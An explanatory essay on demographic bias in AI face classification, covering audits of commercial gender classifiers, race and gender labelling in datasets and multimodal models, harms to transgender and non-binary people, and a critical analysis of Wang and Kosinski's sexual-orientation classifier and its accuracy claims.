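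The companies may also have tuned their products to this particular test. Nobody had given them the benchmark, but the original paper contained enough information to rebuild it. IBM built a version and reported an error rate of 3.5% on darker-skinned women, but it counted only results with a confidence of at least 99%, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted every label. Muthukumar and colleagues tested IBM's service in the same month on their own copy of the benchmark and found an error rate of 17.5%, close to the re-audit's 17.0%.

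It is unclear whether public criticism caused the improvement. FedScoop described Amazon and Kairos as a kind of control group, since the first audit had not named them. The comparison is suggestive, but nobody had tested either company on the benchmark in 2017, so we don't know how much they had improved without being named.

Amazon disputed the re-audit. In January 2019, Matt Wood, an executive at its cloud division, said the test concerned facial analysis and could not show how accurate Amazon's face recognition was. He also said the researchers had used an outdated version of the product, and that Amazon recommended a 99% confidence threshold for police use. Buolamwini replied that a company with bias in one face product should doubt its others too. Dozens of AI researchers later signed a letter defending the work.

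Wood's point about face recognition was fair, but it doesn't address the finding about gender labels, which Amazon was also selling. A later version might have performed better, but customers in August 2018 had the one that Raji and Buolamwini tested. IBM's figures partly support the point about thresholds, but discarding uncertain results can also leave fewer usable answers for some groups.

### Face matching has gaps of its own

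The 2019 NIST study by Grother and colleagues covered 189 face recognition algorithms, and most matched faces more accurately for some groups than for others. When comparing two pictures, the software wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. This supports Buolamwini's advice to check the other products.

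But pictures that a classifier labels with the wrong gender can produce fewer errors of one kind in face matching. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) describes work by Qiu and colleagues, who found that these pictures were less likely than others to be falsely matched with a stranger, but more likely to go unmatched with another picture of the same person. One possible reason is that an unusual hairstyle makes someone look less like other people, and also less like themselves on another day.

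General-purpose models can now compare faces too, but their accuracy also differs between demographic groups. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight models that accept images as well as text, comparing groups at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. In one test, all eight models did worst on African faces. FaceLLM-8B, a model specialised for faces, had an error rate of 35% on African faces and 21% on Asian faces in that test. Differences between women and men were generally smaller.

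The worst-served group changes with the model and the test, so the Gender Shades results don't show that Black women are always the worst served. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about 94.5% of face pairs for both Black women and white men, but only 80.1% for Asian women.

### Balanced data and race labels

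Many developers responded to unequal errors by trying to balance their training data. In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) collected 108,501 faces from Flickr, aiming for balance across seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. They found that a model trained on these pictures was substantially more accurate on new datasets and consistently accurate across race and gender groups. The model's average accuracy in classifying gender on an outside test was 94.4%, according to *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020).

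Balancing training data by race does not guarantee a balance of hairstyles or make-up within each race. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained a classifier on FairFace, using equal numbers of male and female faces, and it still did significantly worse on darker-skinned women in the parliaments. Balancing race and gender may therefore help but leave in place the cue that causes the errors.

FairFace's race labels also record how people look to others. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that crowd workers labelled the faces, a model learned from their answers, and the researchers rechecked faces where the model and the workers disagreed. Using photographs from the web raises a separate problem of consent, which Xiang, Andrews and colleagues aimed to address with a new collection of images in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025).

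Researchers now often use the FairFace classifier to measure things such as how many of an image generator's faces look Black or female, so its own errors matter. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) cites accuracies of 97% for gender, 90% for race and 73% for age. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports higher figures from a check on 1,832 generated faces. FairFace's labels matched the race in the prompt for 95.7% of them and the gender for 99.7%. The figures for DeepFace, another widely available tool, were about 88% and 93%.

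I would be cautious about the higher figures. The researchers used the prompt as the correct label, so a face counted as a Black woman if the prompt had asked for "three Black women". If the generator produces a highly typical face, it is easy to classify. The test shows that the classifier's labels match the generator's depictions of Black women, which is useful for some purposes, but a real person may look much less typical.

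### How current models label gender and race

Results on real photographs are weaker for race. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) tested nine openly available models on about 2,000 FairFace pictures, with equal numbers from each combination of race and gender. The models had to choose one of the seven race labels, so guessing would give about 14% accuracy. The table shows results for the three best models on pictures cropped loosely enough to include some background.

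| Perceived race | InternVL2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Dream-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 91.9% | 87.3% | 93.7% |
| Black | 90.1% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| White | 79.9% | 84.2% | 78.9% |
| Indian | 70.4% | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 57.8% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Latino | 53.5% | 39.1% | 52.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 41.6% | 51.1% | 35.9% |
| All | 69.3% | 68.4% | 68.1% |

The models now recognise groups for which they seem to have a clear prototype, and tend to assign other people to one of those groups. The gap is no longer between lighter and darker skin. When images were cropped more tightly, the model LaViDa-Dream labelled 84% of Southeast Asian faces and 63% of Latino faces as East Asian. Vague categories explain some of these errors, since "Latino" covers people of many appearances and the annotators may also have disagreed.

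Vague categories can't fully explain the errors, because the models make different mistakes on the same faces. LaViDa-LLaDA and LaViDa-Dream share an image-processing component and training procedure but use different language models. LaViDa-LLaDA most often labelled Latino faces Indian or White, rather than East Asian as LaViDa-Dream did. The default label therefore seems to depend partly on the language model.

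Gender labels were much more accurate. With loose crops, all nine models scored between 94% and 97%. Some did better on women and some on men, by at most about six points. Tight crops changed these results sharply for several models. LLaDA-V labelled 97% of women correctly with a loose crop but only 73% with a tight one, while its accuracy on men stayed at about 94%. The model may have relied on hair or clothing to recognise women, which would explain the drop, though the experiment didn't isolate either. But five of the other eight models lost more accuracy on men than on women, two of them only by a small margin.

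Elobaid found similarly small gender gaps on pictures of faces. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly classified about 94% of women and 99% of men in one collection, and about 98% of women and 97% of men in another. With only 120 pictures per group, differences of a few points may be due to chance. Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal scored 95% on the first collection but 49% on the second, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. It had even more trouble with voices. In one test, it labelled nearly everyone female and classified fewer than 2% of men correctly, while Gemini classified more than 99% of speakers correctly.

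The models differed far more when Elobaid asked about skin type or country. Gemini's answer was within one Fitzpatrick type of the recorded one about 90% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Omni classified almost every face in one collection as type III, whatever the person looked like. Google's smaller Gemma 3n labeled 83% of Brazilians and 88% of Mexicans "USA". Gemini identified the right country 83% of the time, but its input was the whole image, so it may have used the surroundings as well as the face.

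Many of these models are small, and none is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, so current systems may do better than these figures suggest. Neither study reports gender errors separately for darker-skinned women, and a good average for women could hide a serious problem. In the FairFace test, one woman in seven was Black, so a model could mislabel 15% of Black women and 1% of the others and still classify 97% of women correctly.

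## What happens to people whom the categories do not fit?

An error rate can't reveal a problem with the list of labels, because the annotator and the classifier usually choose from the same list. If the only labels are "male" and "female", and both choose "female" for a non-binary person (someone who is neither simply a man nor simply a woman), the test counts the answer as correct. Both choices are based on the assumption that everyone is a man or a woman, and no evidence about this person could have led to a different kind of label. This is stereotyping even if the classifier's measured error rate is zero.

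### What researchers assumed about gender

For *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) read 58 papers on recognising gender from faces, published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading outlets for pattern recognition. Of these, 55 treated gender as having two values, 42 as fixed for life, and 35 as a matter of visible bodily features. The bodily view was more common in papers mainly about gender (23 of 28) than in those that used gender only to test a general method (12 of 30).

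Most papers outside these counts left the assumptions unaddressed rather than disputing them, and none of those that avoided the first two proposed another view of gender. However, Keyes sometimes inferred an assumption from a slight remark. Keyes reasonably counted one paper as treating gender as fixed because it described a person tagged as female as possibly "a man in a wig". Another was counted because it listed gender with age and race as biological traits, which is weaker evidence, since age changes. The figure for papers that assumed two genders is probably the most reliable of the three.

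Keyes also read 12 human-computer interaction papers that used such software, mostly to study social networks. None mentioned transgender people or listed the two gender labels as a limitation. One team checked the software's labels against words such as "mother" and "dad" in users' Twitter profiles. The software's label conflicted with these words for about one in six of these users, all of whom had described themselves in terms that fit one of the two labels.

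The proposed uses of gender recognition included an alarm that would alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender walked into a toilet, and a billboard that would show cars to men and dresses to women. Similar systems have reached the public. Some Berlin ticket machines used gender recognition to give women a discount, according to VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software*. *Facing Identity* (2024) discusses the app Giggle, which checked that a face was a woman's before letting the user in. Keyes argued that nobody should excuse mistakes in such systems as an ordinary error rate, because those mistakes would fall disproportionately on people whom toilets, forms and identity documents already fail to accommodate.

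### Commercial classifiers and transgender people

In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) tested this prediction on commercial image-analysis services. Of the ten they examined, eight classified gender, all with exactly two labels. They then collected 2,450 Instagram photographs, each showing a single clear face, with 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used to describe their own gender. The table gives the share that four of the services labelled correctly.

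| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros are not measurements. With only two labels on offer, no answer about these 1,050 pictures could have been right.

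The other gaps are real but need careful interpretation. Transgender people also use #man and #woman, so those rows don't describe only cisgender people (those who are not transgender). This can hardly have distorted the results much, since the services classified about 98% of both groups correctly. A bigger uncertainty is who uses the other tags. Some people who post under #transman are documenting a transition, and they may look less like the men in a training set than trans men who never use the tag. CU Boulder's press release, *Facial recognition software has a gender problem* (2019), overstated the result. It reported errors on transgender people "more than one third of the time", but the average error rates were 12.7% for trans women and 29.5% for trans men. Only Amazon's error rate for trans men exceeded a third.

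Two examples show the effects of forcing a classifier to choose between female and male. One genderqueer user told readers in a caption not to use "girl" or "she", but every service labelled the picture female. In an earlier trial, Clarifai scored a young woman 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. A customer who saw only the label would not know that the scores were almost equal.

Some mistakes also don't match any obvious stereotype. Microsoft's system labelled a bearded trans man female, though a beard is about the strongest conventional sign that someone is a man. Scheuerman and colleagues thought the training data probably lacked transgender people. This is plausible, but none of the companies published enough about their data to check.

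### What transgender people said about it

Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people for *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018). Seven thought that being misgendered (labeled with the wrong gender) by a machine would be worse than being misgendered by a person, three thought it would be about the same, and three thought it would be better.

Participants who thought it worse gave two main reasons. A machine's classification seems objective, so it can feel like a measurement of how far someone falls short. A machine may also give no chance to reply, but "people you can correct", as one participant put it. Those who would mind less said they would blame the software or its designers. None of the 13 could think of a benefit to users, although one hoped the technology might have potential if designers could deal with its dangers.

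The sample is small, recruitment ran largely through Facebook groups and personal contacts, and many of the questions concerned imagined situations, so the interviews can't show how common these views are. Participants disagreed about the remedy. Several objected to having only two labels, but others, including one of the technologists, thought more labels wouldn't help because gender is an internal identity that appearance doesn't reliably indicate.

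### How datasets divide people by race

Race labels have no standard list, which is the opposite of the problem with gender labels. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) reviewed the documentation of 92 collections of face images, 33 of which labelled each picture by race, gender or both. The gender labels were always some version of male and female, but the race labels followed no consistent scheme. Most of the documentation didn't give a source for the categories or explain how they were applied.

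Some datasets built for fairness research use the same four labels: Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) attributes this choice partly to the US census and partly to how distinct the groups look. The labels leave out the Indigenous peoples of the Americas, have no clear place for people from the Middle East and North Africa, and cannot describe anyone of mixed ancestry.

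Khan and Fu tested whether annotators had applied the same four labels consistently across four datasets, FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW. They trained a classifier on each dataset, expecting it to learn the annotators' rules, and then ran all four classifiers on the same faces. The BFW classifier matched 90% of BFW's own labels but only 64% of FairFace's. Some individuals got the same label in nearly every photograph, while the classifiers repeatedly disagreed about others.

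This could mean that the annotators had followed different rules, or that each classifier had been trained on too few kinds of face. To test which, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a new classifier on each third. Classifiers trained on thirds of the same dataset generally agreed with one another slightly more than the four original classifiers did, despite having much less data. Khan and Fu took this as evidence of conflicting rules. The evidence is suggestive, but thirds of the same dataset also share a source of photographs, so the experiment doesn't fully rule out differences in the faces.

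### Which faces count as typical

Agreement also varied between categories. Khan and Fu measured it with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. It averaged 0.78 for Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. Khan and Fu suspected that agreement was highest for Black because the datasets contained a narrower range of Black faces, rather than because the category is clearer, and they collected photographs of eight ethnic groups to test this.

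| Region | Group (faces) | Agreement | Group (faces) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian (46) | 0.89 | Ethiopian (49) | 0.58 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean (34) | 0.96 | Filipino (32) | 0.47 |
| Europe | Icelandic (27) | 0.94 | Sardinian (36) | 0.49 |
| South Asia | Bengali (47) | 0.70 | Balochi (27) | 0.35 |

In each region, the classifiers largely agreed about one group but agreed much less about the other. Khan and Fu suggest that Ethiopians may be rare in the datasets if these draw heavily on pictures from the United States, where most people of African descent have West or Central African ancestry. A dataset can then have equal numbers of Black and White faces even though its Black faces are mainly of people with ancestry from one part of Africa.

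The samples are small. The pictures came from festivals, travel photographers and lists of public figures, so differences between the photographs may explain some of the variation. The contrasts are large enough to support the general point, but they do not support a ranking of the eight groups.

A classifier can score highly even if its categories don't fit some of the people it classifies. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025), a simple classifier built on image features from the model DeepSeek-VL2 assigned faces to four ethnic categories with 95.84% accuracy. This shows that the classifier could reproduce the dataset's division of people into four, but not that the division suits them. The score might be high partly because the dataset has few faces near the boundaries between categories.

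### Nationality and culture

Replacing race with nationality gives more labels, but borders often reflect political history rather than differences in appearance or way of life. Khan and Fu's example is "Indian", which could mean the modern country or the whole subcontinent. Both meanings literally include people in Northeast India whom many annotators would call East Asian. Racial labels also vary by country, and someone who counts as Black in the United States may not count as Black in Brazil.

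Culture is harder still, because a person can change cultures, combine several or grow up outside the one strangers would guess. Image models seem to treat a person's looks, food and surroundings as belonging to the same culture. *When Tom Eats Kimchi* (Kim, Thu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could still identify items from five countries when the apparent ethnicity of the person in the picture changed. GPT-4o did best overall, but for cultures with little data its accuracy differed by up to 58% between the original and altered pictures. *World in a Frame* (2025) tested ten models on about 23,000 generated pictures of food and found that accuracy fell by 14% when the background suggested a culture.

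Neither study asked a model to guess anyone's culture, and newer models may do better. But a model that misidentifies kimchi because an African man is eating it has learned to associate faces with ways of life. An ordinary photo of a Korean family with one Black parent eating dinner could cause the same error.

### Adding labels to the list

Developers can easily add a nonbinary label, but a model may rarely use it. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used InternVL2-8B to label people in generated images as female, male, nonbinary or unclear. The model labeled 332 of 5,675,715 people as nonbinary, or about one in 17,000. The people were not real, so nobody can say how many of the other labels were wrong.

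Using the label "non-binary" more often might not be an improvement. Non-binary people have no common appearance, so a model that readily identified them from images would have to rely on a stereotype of how they look. Image classifiers can hardly avoid obscuring non-binary identities without risking stereotyping them, and vice versa. A 2021 paper by Dev and colleagues, summarised in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026), describes both harms as forms of erasure.

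Researchers can also discard answers that fall outside the main categories. In *Beyond Content* (2025), three models labelled people in generated pictures "male", "female" or "neither". The researchers also assigned "neither" when no two models agreed, then left every "neither" case out of the percentages. This is reasonable for comparing depictions of men and women, but it removes the pictures that didn't fit either category.

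Race labels have the same problem. Atabuzzaman and Thomas tested models on tightly cropped faces and included "Latino" among the seven options, but the model MMaDA-MixCoT got none of the Latino faces right. Mixed ancestry is usually not an option. The sample questions about race in the benchmark *FaceXBench* (2025) offer four answers, sometimes including "Other".

A model may assign a mixed-race face to the minority group. *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan, 2022) examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a piece of text fits an image. The study used 1,000 series of images, each blending one face into another. At the midpoint, CLIP tended to score the minority label higher, much as the American "one-drop rule" classed people with any Black ancestry as Black.

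Language models have one advantage because a text can state how to refer to someone. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts in April 2025. When a text used "he" or "she", the models changed the person's gender less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender, following stereotypes such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. In a text that used "they" for a neighbour called Mr. Jackson, the models also changed the neighbour into a family of Jacksons.

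The problem was worst with titles and family terms, such as "Mrs." or "husband". The test is a little harsh here, because a writer who sees "Mrs. Thompson" has some reason to write "she". But the texts had already used "they" for the person, and the models overrode that evidence about the individual with a generalisation about the title. Both models are now old, so their rates may not apply to current ones.

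### Whether to classify at all

Without the categories, researchers would lose much of the evidence of unequal treatment. The Gender Shades audit relied on male and female labels to show that the products it tested worked poorly for darker-skinned women. Alex Hanna and colleagues argue that researchers cannot ignore race because people's lives are affected by the race others believe them to be. Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes had earlier warned that using racial categories to measure fairness can make them seem natural, and recommended replacing those categories.

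Some audits use crude labels for a narrower reason. *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026) tested speech models using only the labels male and female, because it was studying whether the models chose "he" or "she". It acknowledges that this leaves out non-binary people. The labels describe the behaviour being tested and need not imply a theory of gender.

But the auditor's defence doesn't justify a shop camera labelling every passer-by. An auditor needs labels for a test set, which may contain a few thousand people who agreed to take part. People confuse the two uses partly because auditors themselves often label large collections with classifiers, and then adopt the classifiers' categories.

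Test sets can instead use self-reported labels. These respect what people say about themselves, and Scheuerman and colleagues could not have found the errors on trans men without them. But the labels still depend on the options people are given, as with gay and straight in the orientation study. Seven people whom Scheuerman's team consulted suggested 24 terms for gender between them, and most of the groups those terms describe would be too small for reliable error rates. Self-report can also be the wrong measure. If a guard follows customers who look Black, auditors need to know how the customers look to the guard, whatever they call themselves.

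Another option is to label visible features, as Gender Shades did by using skin type instead of race. SciTechDaily reports that the team behind the 2019 test wanted companies to replace gender categories with labels such as "long hair" or "make-up". These labels require less inference about a person, and they would help an auditor find out which cues cause errors. But a customer could still easily stereotype people by writing a rule that classifies anyone with long hair and make-up as a woman.

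Renaming the categories achieves less. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* suggests that "sex" is a more appropriate word for what its classifiers label. But a photograph of a face doesn't show chromosomes, and a classifier that relies on hairstyle is still responding to presentation. Clarifai called its attribute "gender appearance", with the values "masculine" and "feminine". Those terms describe the output better, but in the 2019 test Clarifai was the least accurate of the four services on trans women.

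Open-ended labels remove the need to choose a single category. The image-labelling tools in the same test could return "boy", "daughter" and "son" for one picture. Developers can write any labels they like for CLIP, but OpenAI's *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) warns that the model will return some result for whatever classes they define. When the options included "thief" and "criminal", CLIP put 16.5% of male faces into a crime-related class. A neutral option does not work equally for everyone either. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) gave CLIP racial labels and the label "person" as options. It labelled 47.9% of White faces "person", but no more than 5% of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian or Latino faces.

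The remaining option is not to classify people at all. The case for this is strongest where a product acts on strangers and the label brings them little benefit. Removing a gender classifier is not enough, because other features can still assign gender. Google's service had no gender classifier in 2019, but its general image labels still included "lady" for a trans man with long wavy hair and red lipstick. One technologist whom Hamidi and colleagues interviewed thought the only real reason to establish someone's gender was to use the right pronouns. A chatbot can ask users for those. Where asking is difficult, as with a billboard, the product can show everyone the same advertisement.

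## What did Wang and Kosinski's study of sexual orientation do and find?

Many people have good reason not to tell a stranger their sexual orientation. Wang and Kosinski wanted to show that ordinary software could guess it from photographs. Kosinski, who teaches at Stanford's business school, had noticed that an Israeli start-up was selling predictions of terrorist leanings based on faces and that Chinese companies were developing software to predict who would break the law, but few people seemed worried. He looked for an intimate trait that would make the danger plain, considered atheism, and settled on sexual orientation, according to The New York Times' *Why Stanford Researchers Tried to Create a ‘Gaydar’ Machine* (2017).

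A draft of the paper drew news coverage and an outcry in September 2017. That month, the American Psychological Association, whose journal had accepted the paper, checked the documents behind its ethics approval and cleared the paper for publication, as KQED's *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication* reports. The final version had appeared by February 2018.

### The photographs and their labels

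Wang and Kosinski copied pictures from more than 75,000 profiles on a US dating website. They counted people looking for same-sex partners as gay and people looking for opposite-sex partners as straight.

From about 300,000 pictures, the researchers kept those that showed a single face, large and clear enough to analyse. They also removed some users at random so that the gay and straight groups had similar sizes and ages. Otherwise, a classifier could have seemed to detect orientation when it was only detecting age. The final set contained 35,326 pictures of 14,776 people, with 3,947 gay men, 3,441 gay women, and the same numbers of straight men and straight women. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, the statistician Andrew Gelman posted an anonymous reanalysis that he had not checked. It could not reproduce these counts or the study's accuracy from the data released later.

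Everyone in the final set was white. The researchers told The New York Times that they could not find enough profiles of gay people from ethnic minorities to get a statistically valid result.

### From a face to a score

Wang and Kosinski cropped each picture to the face and ran it through VGG-Face, an existing neural network designed to tell whether two pictures show the same person. They did not train a neural network to recognise gay people. VGG-Face turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which should stay much the same when a person smiles or moves to a different room, but differ between people.

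The researchers did not change that network and trained only the last stage, a logistic regression. It computes *z*, a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts the weights so that gay people in the examples tend to score close to 1 and straight people close to 0. The researchers used a version called LASSO, which also penalises large weights. This reduces many weights to zero and makes it harder for the model to memorise its examples. They measured accuracy on pictures not used in training.

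This design showed that anyone with standard tools could do the same, which mattered for the privacy warning. It was also meant to keep the classifier from relying on incidental differences between photographs. A network trained from scratch on dating pictures might learn that one group tends to own better cameras, whereas a network built to match faces is more likely to ignore the camera. In their notes on the study, Kosinski and Wang describe the model as trained to focus on fixed features that people cannot easily alter. That seems too strong, because a beard that someone always wears also helps to identify them across pictures.

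### Accuracy compared with human judges

Each main result is an AUC, which here is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen gay person a higher score than a randomly chosen straight person of the same gender. The table also includes results for human judges and for two versions of the test that used less information.

| Basis of the judgment | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges, one picture per person | 0.61 | 0.54 |
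| Classifier, one picture per person | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Classifier, five pictures per person | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Outline of the face only, five pictures per person | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Femininity score only | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They saw one picture of a gay person and one of a straight person side by side, and were advised to use their intuition to choose the one more likely to be heterosexual. The fair comparison is therefore with the classifier's results from a single picture per person. For men, the classifier was still 20 percentage points better.

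The comparison was also uneven because the classifier had learned from thousands of labelled faces from the same website, while the human judges had only their existing beliefs. The result shows that the pictures contained information that untrained people didn't use, but not how well people would do after studying a few thousand labelled examples.

More pictures help because some of the errors come from a single photograph, such as an odd expression or a shadow, and tend to cancel out over several. Extra pictures also show more of how someone habitually dresses, grooms and poses, so either anatomy or style could explain the improvement. The five-picture figures describe a minority of the sample, since there were 35,326 pictures of 14,776 people. That is an average of about 2.4 each, and at most about 35% of people can have had five or more.

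### What the scores depended on

Wang and Kosinski then tried to find out what distinguished the pictures that scored high from those that scored low. In one test, they masked small parts of a picture and recorded how much the classifier's output changed. Masking parts of the face had a large effect and masking the background had very little, which is good evidence that the classifier wasn't responding to the background. But the test can't separate the effect of an eye's shape from that of the make-up around it, since a mask covers both.

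Next, they separately averaged the faces that the classifier rated most likely to be gay and those it rated most likely to be straight. The composite gay man had a narrower jaw, a longer nose, a larger forehead and less facial hair than the composite straight man. The composite gay woman had a larger jaw and a smaller forehead than the composite straight woman.

Other differences were not anatomical. The gay women had darker hair, wore less eye make-up and higher necklines, and smiled less than the straight women. The composites of straight men and gay women had a shadow across the forehead, which Kosinski and Wang traced to baseball caps by checking the individual pictures. The published abstract, reproduced in MindBlog's *Computerized Gaydar* (2018), lists both fixed features, such as nose shape, and transient ones, such as grooming. The composites come from the two ends of the classifier's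 ranking, so they exaggerate the differences between typical gay and straight people in the sample.

The researchers summed up these differences as gender atypicality, meaning that gay men's faces were somewhat more feminine than straight men's, and gay women's somewhat more masculine than straight women's. They measured this with a model that predicted only gender, treating its output as a femininity score. When used alone to distinguish gay from straight people, the score gave an AUC of 0.57 for men and 0.58 for women.

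These effects are small. If you pick one gay and one straight man from the sample at random, the gay man's face will score as more feminine 57% of the time. Someone who used the stereotype of the feminine gay man to guess which of the two was gay would do only slightly better than chance. Kosinski and Wang also point out that an average difference does not make every gay man more feminine than every straight man, just as women's longer average lifespan does not rule out very old men.

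The low figures also leave much of the classifier's accuracy unexplained. A single femininity score combines the jaw, eyebrows, smile and everything else into one number, while the logistic regression can weigh many details separately. The classifier may therefore have used gender-related details that are lost in the overall score, but it may equally have used differences unrelated to femininity. The composites don't show how much each contributed.

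Another test used only the outline of the face, with no skin, eyes, hair or make-up. With five pictures per person, the AUC was 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women. This result is the researchers' best evidence that face shape matters as well as grooming, although critics dispute whether an outline taken from a snapshot measures the shape of the skull.

### The Facebook test

People choose dating pictures to attract partners, so these might reveal orientation in ways that other pictures don't. Wang and Kosinski tested this with Facebook pictures of gay men. Their classifier, trained on dating-site pictures, distinguished these men from straight men on the dating site 74% of the time, but from gay men on the site only 53% of the time.

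Comparing gay men on Facebook with gay men on the dating site tested whether the classifier had learned how gay men photograph themselves for dating. If it had, the men on Facebook should have had lower scores, and the classifier could have told the two groups apart. Its accuracy was 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the scores did not depend much on the dating site.

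The test did not include straight men from Facebook. If Facebook pictures generally got higher scores than dating pictures, straight men's Facebook pictures would also have been more likely to be classified as gay, and part of the 74% accuracy would have come from the change of website. That accuracy was seven points below the 81% for a single dating picture, though Kosinski and Wang call it comparable to the accuracy on the dating site. The test supports the claim that the classifier works outside one website, but not strongly.

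### Why 0.91 does not mean 91% correct

Most news coverage used the figure of 91%. Jonathan Metzl, who directs a centre for medicine and society at Vanderbilt University, told The New York Times that headlines made the software sound almost like an X-ray for sexual orientation. That figure comes from a test in which every pair contained exactly one gay man and one straight man. Someone scanning faces in a crowd has no such guarantee and must judge each man separately.

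That decision requires a threshold, and the study's AUC does not specify one. As a rough estimate, if the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUC of 0.91 would label about 83% of each group correctly at the threshold where it is equally accurate for both. With one picture per man, the AUC is 0.81 and the figure is about 73%.

The other difficulty is the base rate. Half the people in the study were gay, but Kosinski and Wang put the share in the population at about 7%. They illustrate the effect with a group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and five pictures of each man. The table shows the results of labeling only the men with the highest scores as gay. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 men labeled correctly.

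| Men labelled gay | Gay men among them | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 highest scores | 9 | 90% | 13% | 93.8% |
| 30 highest scores | 23 | 77% | 33% | 94.6% |
| 100 highest scores | 47 | 47% | 67% | 92.4% |
| Nobody | 0 | none | 0% | 93.0% |

Labeling the 100 highest-ranked men as gay mislabels 53 of them and misses 23 gay men. Even a perfect classifier would mislabel 30 of the 100, because there are only 70 gay men to find. Labeling only the top ten correctly identifies nine gay men but misses the other 61.

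Compared with picking men at random, the classifier still does very well. A random 100 would contain about seven gay men, so 47 is nearly seven times as many, and nine out of ten is about 13 times what chance would give. The example depends on having five pictures, though. With the same bell-curve assumption as before, the top 100 would contain about 30 gay men if the classifier had only one picture of each man. (For five pictures the assumption gives about 44, close to the 47 in the example.)

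Critics objected that calling everyone straight would be right 93% of the time, which beats the classifier's 91%. Kosinski and Wang accept the arithmetic and reply that accuracy is a poor measure for rare groups. Their reply is sound, but they conceded more than they needed to, because the classifier's 0.91 is an AUC and can't be compared directly with an accuracy. On their own figures, labelling only the top 30 as gay gives an accuracy of 94.6%, slightly better than calling everyone straight.

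William Cox, a psychologist who studies stereotypes, also treated the classifier's AUC of 0.91 as if it meant that the classifier gets 91% of each group right. He assumed that 5% of people are gay. Out of 1,000 people, the classifier would then label about 130 as gay, and 85 of them would be straight. Cox concluded that nearly two-thirds of the "gay" labels would be wrong, but for a classifier with an AUC of 0.91, that estimate is, if anything, too low. If the classifier got 83% of each group right, about four-fifths of those labels would be wrong. A user could avoid many of these errors by choosing a higher threshold, but the classifier would then miss more gay people.

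Wang and Kosinski also compare the classifier's 91% with 85% for mammograms and 90% for modern diagnostic tools for Parkinson's disease. The comparison may reassure readers more than it should. Screening for a rare disease also produces many false alarms, but doctors can catch them with further tests, whereas no further test can clear a man whom the police or his family suspect of being gay.

Such a tool can be harmful even if it produces false alarms. If the proportions in the example held for a million men, the top 1% would contain about 9,000 gay men and 1,000 straight ones. A government that wanted to persecute gay people might find that list useful and not care about the mistakes.

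### The prenatal hormone theory

Wang and Kosinski used the prenatal hormone theory of sexual orientation to explain the facial differences. Androgens, a group of hormones that includes testosterone, influence how male and female bodies come to differ before birth. According to the theory, gay men were exposed to less androgen in the womb than is typical for males, and gay women to more than is typical for females. Androgens also influence the differences between male and female faces. If both claims are true, gay people's faces should on average be somewhat atypical for their gender, as the researchers reported.

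Wang and Kosinski varied over time in how much support they claimed for the prenatal hormone theory. According to KQED, they wrote in a draft that their results "provide strong support" for it. In the published abstract, they say only that the results are consistent with the theory, but add that the findings advance understanding of the origins of sexual orientation. In their notes, they write that the study is "not about sexual orientation or its origins" and that agreement with the theory does not prove it.

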